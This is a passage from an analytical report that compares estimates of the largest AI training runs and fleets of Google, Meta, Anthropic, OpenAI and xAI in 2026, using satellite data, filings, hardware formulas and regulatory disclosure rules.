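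Google may have done a training run that large without outsiders being able to tell. Epoch AI gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because improved training methods would probably make an estimate from test scores too high. It gives none for Gemini 2.5 Pro because that model does extra computation while answering, which also raises its scores. For both models, it concludes only that the training run probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, a threshold GPT-4 had passed by 2023.

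The prediction was right that Google had the chips, but it was a poor guide to the size of Google's known training runs.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* confirms that Google trained the model on TPUs and explains that training can be spread over many of them, but it gives too little information to estimate the training compute from the hardware.

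Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on the company's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) in July that Google had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4. CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* quotes him as saying that competing at the frontier would require "much larger base models" and that Google was devoting a lot of its computing capacity to this effort. That is some evidence against the view that Google Cloud's customers had left DeepMind without enough chips. But Pichai was comparing Gemini 4 with Google's earlier models, so his remarks don't show whether its run was larger than GPT-6 Astra's.

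Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the first Gemini 4 model on September 30, and Google made it generally available on October 13. The announcement came 70 days after Pichai's remarks to investors. Pretraining had begun before then, on a date that Google has not given, but the 70 days also had to cover reinforcement learning and safety tests. If the run lasted about 70 days in all, the hardware formula gives the computing capacity that Google would have needed to match the estimate for Astra. One H100e performs about 9.9×10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. At 35 percent utilization:

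9.4×10^26 ÷ (9.9×10^14 × 0.35 × 6,048,000) ≈ 450,000 H100e

That is about a quarter of the capacity at Google's listed campuses in mid-June. No single campus had that much, so Google would have had to combine several. Either the Ohio group or the Iowa and Nebraska group would have been large enough if Google had used nearly every chip there. With 8-bit numbers, the run would have needed only about 225,000 H100e, which Pryor could have supplied alone.

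## The cases for Meta and Anthropic

Meta, like SpaceXAI, owns its chips and has put hundreds of thousands of them on one campus, but none of its known training runs is close to the record size. Anthropic owns almost no chips, but one informal estimate of its largest run is higher than the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Meta's two giant sites

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in 2025 that the company's AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, would have "industry-leading levels of compute". The plan depends on two sites, Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, and Hyperion in Louisiana. Meta expected Prometheus to draw more than a gigawatt by 2026, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). Meta's claim depends on Prometheus for now, because Epoch AI's mid-2026 forecast puts Hyperion's capacity at zero in December 2026. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have about two and a half times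 the current capacity of Colossus 2 at the start of 2028.

Meta has put many of the chips at Prometheus in large weatherproof tents, which Cleanview estimates take half as long to build as ordinary buildings. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that the first five buildings on the campus took two to three years to build. City permits show that Meta started five tents of about 125,000 square feet each between April and June 2026, and satellite images show that all five are now standing. The tents are less reliable, however, because they have no backup diesel generators.

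The tents have no generators, so analysts have no generator permits to work from. The tents get their electricity from two 200-megawatt gas plants that the energy company Williams is building beside them. The exhaust stacks of the plants' gas turbines are visible in satellite images, and Epoch AI counted seven at the southern plant in January 2026 and ten in March.

### How the estimate for Prometheus fell

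In June 2026, Epoch AI forecast that Prometheus would have 1.0 million H100e in October, but it fell well short. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated on October 2, also lowers some of the June estimates for dates that had already passed.

| Date | June data (H100e) | October data (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| January 18, 2026 | 410,000 | 419,000 |
| March 12, 2026 | 490,000 | 419,000 |
| May 18, 2026 | 680,000 | 419,000 |
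| Late August 2026 | 840,000 (forecast) | 536,000 |
| October 1, 2026 | 1,000,000 (forecast) | 536,000 |
| November 30, 2026 | – | 770,000 (forecast) |
| July 14, 2027 | – | 989,000 (forecast) |

The main reason seems to be that the tents were ready before their power supply. In May, the tents near the southern gas plant looked structurally complete, but work continued around them and at the plant. On August 31, the company RAAD filmed the site with an infrared drone. The roof vents of four of the six southern tents were warm, and about 139 of the plant's 200 megawatts of turbines appeared to be running. The two signs agree well, at 67 percent of the tents and 69 percent of the turbine capacity. The northern tents also looked finished, but none of the turbines at their plant was running on September 8.

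The 770,000 H100e in the late-November ranking is therefore a forecast that Epoch AI had made by early October. Epoch AI assumed that both gas plants would be fully running by November 30, although the documents behind the forecast give dates from the third quarter to "late 2026". Each tent adds about 29,000 H100e. If only the southern plant were finished, Prometheus would have about 595,000 H100e, well behind Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta.

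In the October figures, Prometheus also never held the record for largest site, which it had held twice in the June data. Amazon's New Carlisle site had 470,000 H100e before Prometheus reached 419,000, and New Carlisle had 690,000 by late March.

### Meta's known runs

Even the lower figures would be enough for a very large training run. At 35 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, 419,000 H100e could match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra in about 75 days. Meta had that much capacity at Prometheus from January 2026, but there is no public sign that it used the whole site to train one model.

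Meta's disclosed runs are much smaller. It trained Llama 3 405B, its leading model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, with about twice the computation of GPT-4. The largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. Outside estimates put Behemoth at about 5×10^25 FLOP, around a nineteenth of the figure for Astra. This is plausible, since the hardware formula implies that 32,000 H100s would need about 52 days under the same assumptions.

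Meta had far more chips than that when it trained Behemoth. By late 2024 it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its largest models. measuredai's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes a cluster of 129,000 chips that Meta assembled within months by emptying five data center buildings, and treats it as the template for linking the buildings at Prometheus. Epoch AI notes that Meta may never have used its whole 100,000-chip cluster for a full training run.

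Behemoth is too old to show what Meta trains at Prometheus, and Epoch AI's September 2026 account of Meta's lab gives no chip count or compute total for any later run. The case for Meta in 2026 therefore rests on the size of the site, since no training run of matching scale is known.

### Recommendations and advertising

Meta also uses AI chips to choose which posts and ads people see. These systems are now large transformers, the same kind of neural network as a language model. Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs and uses them to make trillions of recommendations a day. They support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so Meta gives up potential revenue when it assigns chips to its AI lab instead.

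Meta has not disclosed how it divides its chips between recommendation systems and the lab. In early 2025, it told investors that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. The split could still vary widely, because the core business also buys things other than AI chips. For example, if AI accounted for 70 percent of capital spending and the core business for 51 percent, recommendation systems might account for only 30 percent of the AI spending. Some industry commentators guessed in mid-2025 that 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs went to recommendations. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the capacity that Meta added in 2025 to the lab.

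Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 follows these steps:

- Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, about a fifth of it in chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs.
- About 74 percent was installed and running, which leaves 1.72 million.
- The lab had about 52 percent of that, or roughly 890,000.
- Rented chips added about 90,000, for a total of just under 1 million.

The lab's share matters most. Epoch AI estimates it at 33 to 81 percent, which would give the lab between 570,000 and 1.4 million H100e, excluding rented chips.

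Meta probably has room to run its recommendation and advertising systems elsewhere, though, if it wants Prometheus for training. Epoch AI's June data lists four other Meta sites, in Jeffersonville, Kuna, Rosemount and Temple, with a combined 780,000 H100e by the end of September. That total may be too high, as the June figures for Prometheus were.

### Anthropic's rented fleet

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) takes both figures from the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing.

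A developer can rent a very large fleet of chips because other companies borrow the money to buy them. In Anthropic's case, the lender relies on Anthropic's promise to pay rent. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal for about $36 billion of debt, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which a separate company would buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan. Anthropic may not remain only a tenant. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the company also intends to set up its own data centers.

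Anthropic's largest site is in New Carlisle, Indiana, the main campus of Amazon's Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. The table lists the other large sites that Epoch AI connects with Anthropic.

| Site | Chip owner | Computing capacity (H100e) | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | November 2026 |
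| Madison Mega Site | Amazon | 510,000 | September 2026 (forecast) |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | 293,000 | November 2026 |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | 280,000 | May 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (Anthropic's part) | SpaceX | about 240,000 | June 2026 |
| Ridgeland | Amazon | 170,000 | May 2026 |
| Total | | about 2,300,000 | |

The Colossus 2 figure assumes that Anthropic had about 95,000 GB200s there under its June contract with SpaceX, which the two companies have since expanded. The total leaves out the TPUs that Anthropic rents in Google's data centers and the Nvidia chips it rents from other cloud companies. But Anthropic shares Lake Mariner with G42, an Emirati company, and Epoch AI is less certain that Anthropic is the only user of the Madison site.

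Even if the total is right, Anthropic can't easily use all of these chips for one run, because they come from three manufacturers, need different software and are in several states. Amazon remains its primary training partner, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic expands partnership with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts*. New Carlisle is therefore the most likely place for Anthropic's largest runs.

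### The memo from a competitor

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. The estimate starts from OpenAI's memo to its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity. Kim describes OpenAI using the comparison as a selling point in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

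Epoch AI allows for this with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It then assumes that Trainium2 chips accounted for 52 percent of the power. Those chips supply about 754 H100e per megawatt, and the Nvidia chips and TPUs in the rest of the fleet supply about 977:

0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 861 H100e per megawatt

1,377 MW × 861 ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Raising the Trainium share from 20 to 80 percent reduces the result only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million, so an error in the memo would matter much more.

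Evidence about Anthropic's chips supports the memo, while evidence about its spending raises doubts. Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025. With its Nvidia chips and TPUs added, a total above 1 million is reasonable. But Anthropic spent only $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42 percent as much as OpenAI, which seems low for a company with three quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. If neither explanation is enough, the memo overstated Anthropic's fleet, though one would expect OpenAI to understate it.

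Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a February podcast interview, which Kim quotes, that the company was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players".

The gap was smaller in research and training. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* divides Anthropic's 2025 spending into $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference. If Anthropic split its chips in the same 60:40 ratio, it was using about 720,000 H100e for research and training at the end of the year, compared with roughly 900,000 at OpenAI.

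### Spending in 2026

Anthropic's public filings have since replaced some of this guesswork. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's computing bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than its computing bill for the previous six months. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* compares this with $433 million in all of 2023. However, about half of the third-quarter total paid for short-term capacity, which Anthropic uses when demand exceeds its long-term contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put the short-term share at $5.0 billion and describe it as more expensive than the rest.

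Most of that money probably went to SpaceX, since three months of Anthropic's rental fees there come to about the same amount. Anthropic had said it would use the Colossus chips for inference. If it did, its training capacity grew much less than its spending in the third quarter.

The short-term capacity also cost enough to affect Anthropic's results. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion.

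The amended filing also lists $895.4 billion of future computing commitments, a figure highlighted in Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026). The total is a poor measure of current capacity. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion depends on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated, and only $4.3 billion of that falls due by the end of September 2027.

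Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposes to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 to $63 billion before fees, enough to pay for about a year and a half of computing at the third-quarter rate of spending.

Forecasts of Anthropic's capacity exceed the total at its known sites. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives 5 gigawatts for 2026 and over 15 for 2028, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* mentions third-party forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for Anthropic and OpenAI. At the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, 5 gigawatts would be about 4.3 million H100e, nearly twice the total in the table. The rest would have to be at sites that outsiders haven't linked to Anthropic, or not be running yet. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists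 agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 of TPUs from Google and Broadcom, but Anthropic doesn't expect its new TPU capacity to start arriving until 2027.

### The estimate for Claude Mythos 5

An independent commentator has estimated that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's leading models of 2026, took about 1.3×10^27 FLOP to pretrain. That would be about 40 percent more than the estimate for Astra, even without counting the compute used for Mythos 5's reinforcement learning.

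The calculation starts from the assumption that a leading developer had 1 to 2 gigawatts in all at the end of 2025 and could spare about 300 megawatts to pretrain one model. That is enough for 200,000 H100s or about 300,000 Trainium2 chips. It then assumes 8-bit numbers, 40 percent utilization and three months of training:

200,000 × 2×10^15 × 0.40 × 7,900,000 ≈ 1.3×10^27 FLOP

None of these inputs comes from Mythos 5 itself, so the result is an estimate of what any leading developer could have done by early 2026. The commentator thinks Mythos 5 is "probably" a model of that size. Anthropic charges twice as much per token for Mythos 5 as for its earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which is consistent with that view but doesn't establish it, because price depends on profit margins as well as size.

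The number format matters most. The table applies the same assumptions to both models, with 200,000 H100s for Mythos 5 and 100,000 GB200s for Astra.

| Assumptions for three months of training | Claude Mythos 5 (FLOP) | GPT-6 Astra (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 1.3×10^27 | 1.6×10^27 |
| 16-bit numbers, 35% utilization | 5.5×10^26 | 6.9×10^26 |

Astra is larger in both rows because 100,000 GB200s are faster in total than 200,000 H100s. Mythos 5 appears larger only when one compares an 8-bit calculation for Anthropic with the published estimate for OpenAI, which may use different assumptions.

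Anthropic had the means for such a run. New Carlisle had more than twice the required number of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta's long-term rentals, the chips would have cost about $590 million, or 14 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing for research and training that year.

Neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI appears to have published anything that tests the estimate directly. The spending figures reported from Anthropic's filing cover the whole company, and Epoch AI's database, which ranks Astra first, has no estimate for Mythos 5 as high as 1.3×10^27.

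## The case that outsiders cannot name a leader

GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training computation of any model in Epoch AI's database. A sceptic would answer that the runs most likely to have used more computation than Astra's have no estimate, and that many of the published estimates are too rough to rank.

### The missing figures

Epoch AI counts 1,102 models as notable, and Our World in Data reports that about half of them have no figure for training computation. Many of the models without one are the newest leading models, which are the main candidates for the largest run. Figures were missing for older models too. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 44 of the 70 notable models of 2023 had one.

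In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It gave no compute estimate for eight of them, four from OpenAI and four from Google. Both xAI models on the list had estimates with the best precision label, because xAI and Musk had talked about the chips and the training time. A ranking of known runs therefore favors companies that talk about their hardware.

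Unannounced models are missing from the public evidence. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period are probably public knowledge, which is reasonable for past years, since a company that spends that much on a model usually wants to sell it. But models become public only some time after they are trained. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a six-month delay hides about 2.2-fold growth, which is more than Astra's estimated lead over Grok 4.

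OpenAI has at least one strong unreleased model. In November 2026, it published a chart of how well its models predict text, in which an internal model outperformed GPT-6.2 Astra, the public successor to Astra. OpenAI did not give the size of either training run. SpaceXAI has been training Grok 5 since at least May.

### How wide the estimates are

Epoch AI assigns its confidence labels, each of which stands for a 90 percent range, according to how much its researchers had to assume.

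| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | The developer reports the total, or researchers have to assume only the utilization |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | Another detail, such as the number format, is also unknown |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | Researchers have only plausible ranges or secondhand reports for the hardware and duration |

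Epoch AI's example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, the model commentators most often compare others to. The "speculative" label is based on the least certain of three values (computation, parameters and training data), so the computation estimate can be more certain than the label suggests.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, shows how much depends on interpretation. Epoch AI put it at 1.5×10^26 FLOP and called it speculative. The researchers had no information about the hardware. They started from an older and smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had probably taken 1×10^25 to 4×10^25 FLOP, and reasoned that Opus 4 was a scaled-up relative that had probably taken between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26. That is a fourfold range. The database's definition of "speculative" gives a much wider one:

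lowest value = 1.5×10^26 ÷ 31 ≈ 4.8×10^24 FLOP

highest value = 1.5×10^26 × 31 ≈ 4.7×10^27 FLOP

This range puts Opus 4's training computation anywhere from less than a quarter of GPT-4's to five times GPT-6 Astra's. The fourfold range is more believable because Epoch AI estimated it for Opus 4 specifically, but it depends on a guess about how Anthropic's models are related.

GPT-4.5's training computation is similarly unclear. The same list gives it 6.4×10^25 FLOP, estimated from test scores. But the note on Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model, and Grok 3's figure is seven times as high. Estimates from test scores can be wrong by a similar margin. When Epoch AI tried the method on DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model whose training computation it knew, its estimate was 4.6 times too high.

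### Executives, suppliers, leaks and filings

Executives know how large their runs are, but they want to impress customers, recruits and investors, and they choose which numbers to give. Brockman gave a chip count for Astra but no duration. Musk has often announced capacity before it was running. Such statements are most useful when someone can check them against a photograph or a permit.

A chip supplier knows what it has sold, but it is an unreliable source on how long a customer used those chips for a single training run. It also profits if people believe that better models need more chips. Competitors are biased toward understating one another's compute, as in OpenAI's memo on Anthropic's capacity.

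Leaks are the least reliable evidence because usually nobody is accountable for them. In August 2026, *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, repeated a leaker's claim that GPT-6 Astra had 10 trillion parameters and would come out that month. The leaker also described a separate, larger model called "Doug", which was "not GPT-6" and would follow by November. Astra came out in September, and LifeArchitect's page *GPT 6* lists "Doug" as GPT-6's internal name. If LifeArchitect is right, readers of the leak counted one model as two.

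Securities filings deserve more trust than posts. In the United States, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify its annual report, and investors or regulators can sue the company over material misstatements. Securities law can also apply to a misleading post, but posts rarely go through the same review.

Even so, lawyers write filings to tell investors about money and risk, which they can do without mentioning a training run. Nvidia's report for the year that ended in January 2026, for example, mentions the unnamed "AI research and deployment company", very likely OpenAI, without giving the revenue or the number of chips involved. Epoch AI notes that companies often use 10 percent of revenue as the threshold for disclosing a large customer, but Nvidia's wording leaves it unclear whether OpenAI's rentals reached that level. Even an exact sum would have covered chips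 for serving users as well as for training.

AI developers' own filings have the same limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That would pay for about ten runs the size of Astra's at a long-term rental price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, assuming 16-bit numbers and 35 percent utilization. Anthropic's short-term capacity costs more, but even at twice the price the money would cover about five. The spending is as consistent with many small runs and a lot of inference as it is with a record run.

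### Reading the size from the finished model

Anyone can use a released model and try to infer its size from how it behaves. The model's price is a weak clue because it includes profit.

Speed looks like a more promising clue to a model's size, but it also depends on the model's design. A larger model performs more operations for each token, so it should be slower on the same chips. A September 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* measured how long models take to begin answering as the input gets longer. The delay grew with the square of the input's length for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so doubling a long document would roughly quadruple the wait, while it would roughly double the wait for two of Anthropic's Claude 5 models. Comparing the models' speeds could therefore give different results for a short question and a long document, even though their sizes stay the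 same.

Some outsiders estimate a model's size from the memory of the machines that serve it. In the LessWrong discussion *my picture of the present in ai*, one commenter supposes that OpenAI designed a model code-named Spud to fit on a single Nvidia rack, which has 14 to 20 terabytes of fast memory. From this the commenter infers that Spud has 6 to 7 trillion parameters. If OpenAI stores each parameter in 4 bits, the same rack could hold a model with 12 to 15 trillion, but the commenter considers that too sudden a jump.

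Even a correct parameter count would leave the size of the run open. The same commenter assumes that about an eighth of the parameters are active for each token, as in GPT-4. Another points out that the Chinese model Kimi K2 uses only about a thirtieth. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens:

one eighth active: 6 × 1.25×10^12 × 10^14 = 7.5×10^26 FLOP

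one thirtieth active: 6 × 3.3×10^11 × 10^14 ≈ 2.0×10^26 FLOP

The number of tokens is usually unknown too, which widens the range further.

Outsiders also cannot tell from performance which model took more computation to train. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra was ahead in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

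Better data and methods can replace a lot of computation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, and better designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or nearly twofold a year. At that rate, a developer whose data and designs were one year ahead could match a rival's model with about half the computation, and the estimates for Astra and Grok 4 differ by no more than that. The experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of Astra's estimated total, so the exact factors may not hold for the largest runs.

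Grok 4's results suggest that improvements in training methods matter at full scale. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's November chart gave outsiders a more direct view of pretraining by showing pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69. At 60 percent, the loss would be 0.51.

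OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on code from its own software. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the results for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The models' loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. They describe loss with a formula such as:

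loss = E + A ÷ C^α

C is the training computation, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, and A and α are constants. If computation grows by a constant factor every year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by a constant percentage every year, so each year's fall is a little smaller than the last.

Whether OpenAI's runs suddenly became enormous depends on how fast its pretraining runs had been growing before. With the other terms fixed, a fall seven times as fast requires raising the yearly growth factor to about the seventh power. If OpenAI's pretraining computation had been growing fivefold a year, it would have had to grow about 90,000-fold a year since February, which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.3-fold a year, growth of about sixfold a year would be enough.

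In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) defends something close to the slow-growth explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and began using chips it already had. On this account, larger runs and better methods arrived together, so the chart can't be used to separate their effects.

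The individual scores support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 were also close. Either the later model in each pair took about as much pretraining computation as the earlier one, or better methods let OpenAI reach a similar loss with less. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show which explanation is correct.

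The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI concedes its test data is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

Loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Readers can't compare it directly with OpenAI's to see who is ahead, because loss depends on the test text and on how each company divides text into tokens.

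### What governments may know

Regulators can learn more than the public does. Caputo (2025) argues that pretraining has been fairly easy for them to follow because it uses scarce resources, especially chips and energy.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as one that may pose "systemic risks". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the computation used and the training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission must publish a list of these models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the list does not have to include each model's training computation. Officials may therefore be able to rank the largest runs, while the public learns only that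 they passed the threshold.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later stages such as reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, on matters such as its intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it summaries of risks from models they use internally. The law does not require developers to tell the state or the public how far above 10^26 operations a model's training went.

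A 2023 executive order gave the US government a more direct source by requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above that level.

Both thresholds are now too low to identify a leader. Astra's estimated training compute is 94 times the European threshold and more than nine times the Californian one. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

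A few outsiders also get private access. METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and published a redacted version of its findings. Cotra (2026) was on METR's staff but had not seen the unredacted report when writing *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

### What rough estimates can rule out

The sceptical case is weaker against estimates of capacity than against estimates of training runs, because researchers can often measure capacity in more than one way. Epoch AI calculated the size of OpenAI's fleet from power and from spending and got nearly the same result, but the same two kinds of evidence give conflicting results for Anthropic.

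When different methods give conflicting estimates of a company's compute, the number of chips deployed can set an upper limit. According to Epoch AI, Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total by early 2026. Those chips are equivalent to about 920,000 H100s, so Anthropic can't have had more Trainium2 compute than that at the time, even if estimates based on its power or spending are higher.

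Wide ranges can also rule out a company. At the end of 2025, the 90 percent range for SpaceXAI's fleet ended at 700,000 H100e and the range for OpenAI's began at 1.25 million, so SpaceXAI almost certainly did not have the largest fleet. The same reasoning works for some training runs. If Epoch AI's fourfold range for Claude Opus 4 is right, the model used less than half the compute estimated for Grok 3, which came out three months earlier. This rules out one Anthropic model from 2025, but not the company's 2026 models.

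For GPT-6 Astra, the hardware formula gives the smallest fleet that could have matched the estimate. Take generous assumptions of nine months of training and 50 percent utilization, with 16-bit numbers:

9.4×10^26 ÷ (9.9×10^14 × 0.50 × 2.37×10^7) ≈ 80,000 H100e

With 8-bit numbers, 40,000 would be enough. Few organizations can give that much capacity to one model for nine months, so the calculation excludes nearly all universities and start-ups, but none of the five big American developers. SpaceXAI had the smallest of their fleets at the end of 2025, and even the low end of its range was 551,000 H100e.

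## How much of Colossus was running when it was announced

A company can announce a cluster when it has installed the chips, when it has enough electricity and cooling to run them, or when the chips start working together on one job. These dates can be months apart, so an outsider who treats the announcement as the starting date may use too many chips in the hardware formula. The two Colossus sites in Memphis are the best place to measure this error because Elon Musk announces specific numbers and dates for them, and researchers have compared these with satellite images, turbine counts and company filings.

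### Colossus 1 in the summer of 2024

On July 22, 2024, Musk announced that xAI had begun training on 100,000 H100s in Memphis. SpaceX later gave the cluster's power as about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the site's existing 8-megawatt substation could supply only about 6,000 H100s, so the rest of the power had to come from generators on the site.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that 25,000 H100s, with 35 megawatts of IT power, were running on August 11, almost three weeks after the announcement. It estimates that the full 100,000, with 139 megawatts, were running on September 2.

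Fortune (2024) reported that xAI brought the cluster online over the Labor Day weekend. Musk wrote on Labor Day that the whole job had taken 122 days "from start to finish". This fits a September completion much better than a July one. If all 100,000 chips had been running on July 22, the 122 days would have begun on March 22, a month before Epoch AI's first sign of construction at the site. So when Musk posted in July, xAI had at most started training on a fraction of the chips.

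Epoch AI may have taken the September date from Musk's own announcement, which makes it less certain. The power supply was still temporary. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reported in 2025 that the 150-megawatt substation had only just connected to the grid, and an image from March 6 of that year shows a second substation without its final connection. Until then, xAI needed gas turbines for most of the site's electricity.

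xAI gave the first public sign of very large training jobs on February 17, 2025, when it reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". The site had 200,000 GPUs by then. The wording doesn't establish that a single job used all 150,000.

Capacity can also fall after a site opens. In September 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Colossus 1 from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e because xAI had removed some chillers while still installing cooling towers. Epoch AI restored the higher figure from November 7, when the site was due to get power from a third substation. If Epoch AI is right, xAI could not fully use about a quarter of the site's computing capacity for at least seven weeks, although it still owned all the chips.

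### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". In the same post, he promised an upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site was running but would probably not reach a gigawatt until May. Tom's Hardware reported the exchange.

The gigawatt matches the number of chips that xAI had advertised for the site, which was 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. SpaceX's prospectus says that the first 110,000 GB200s there have about 210 megawatts of "compute power", or 1.91 kilowatts each. At that rate:

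550,000 × 1.91 kW ≈ 1,050 MW

Epoch AI started from the cooling equipment, which it estimated could handle about 350 megawatts:

350 MW ÷ 1.91 kW ≈ 183,000 GPUs

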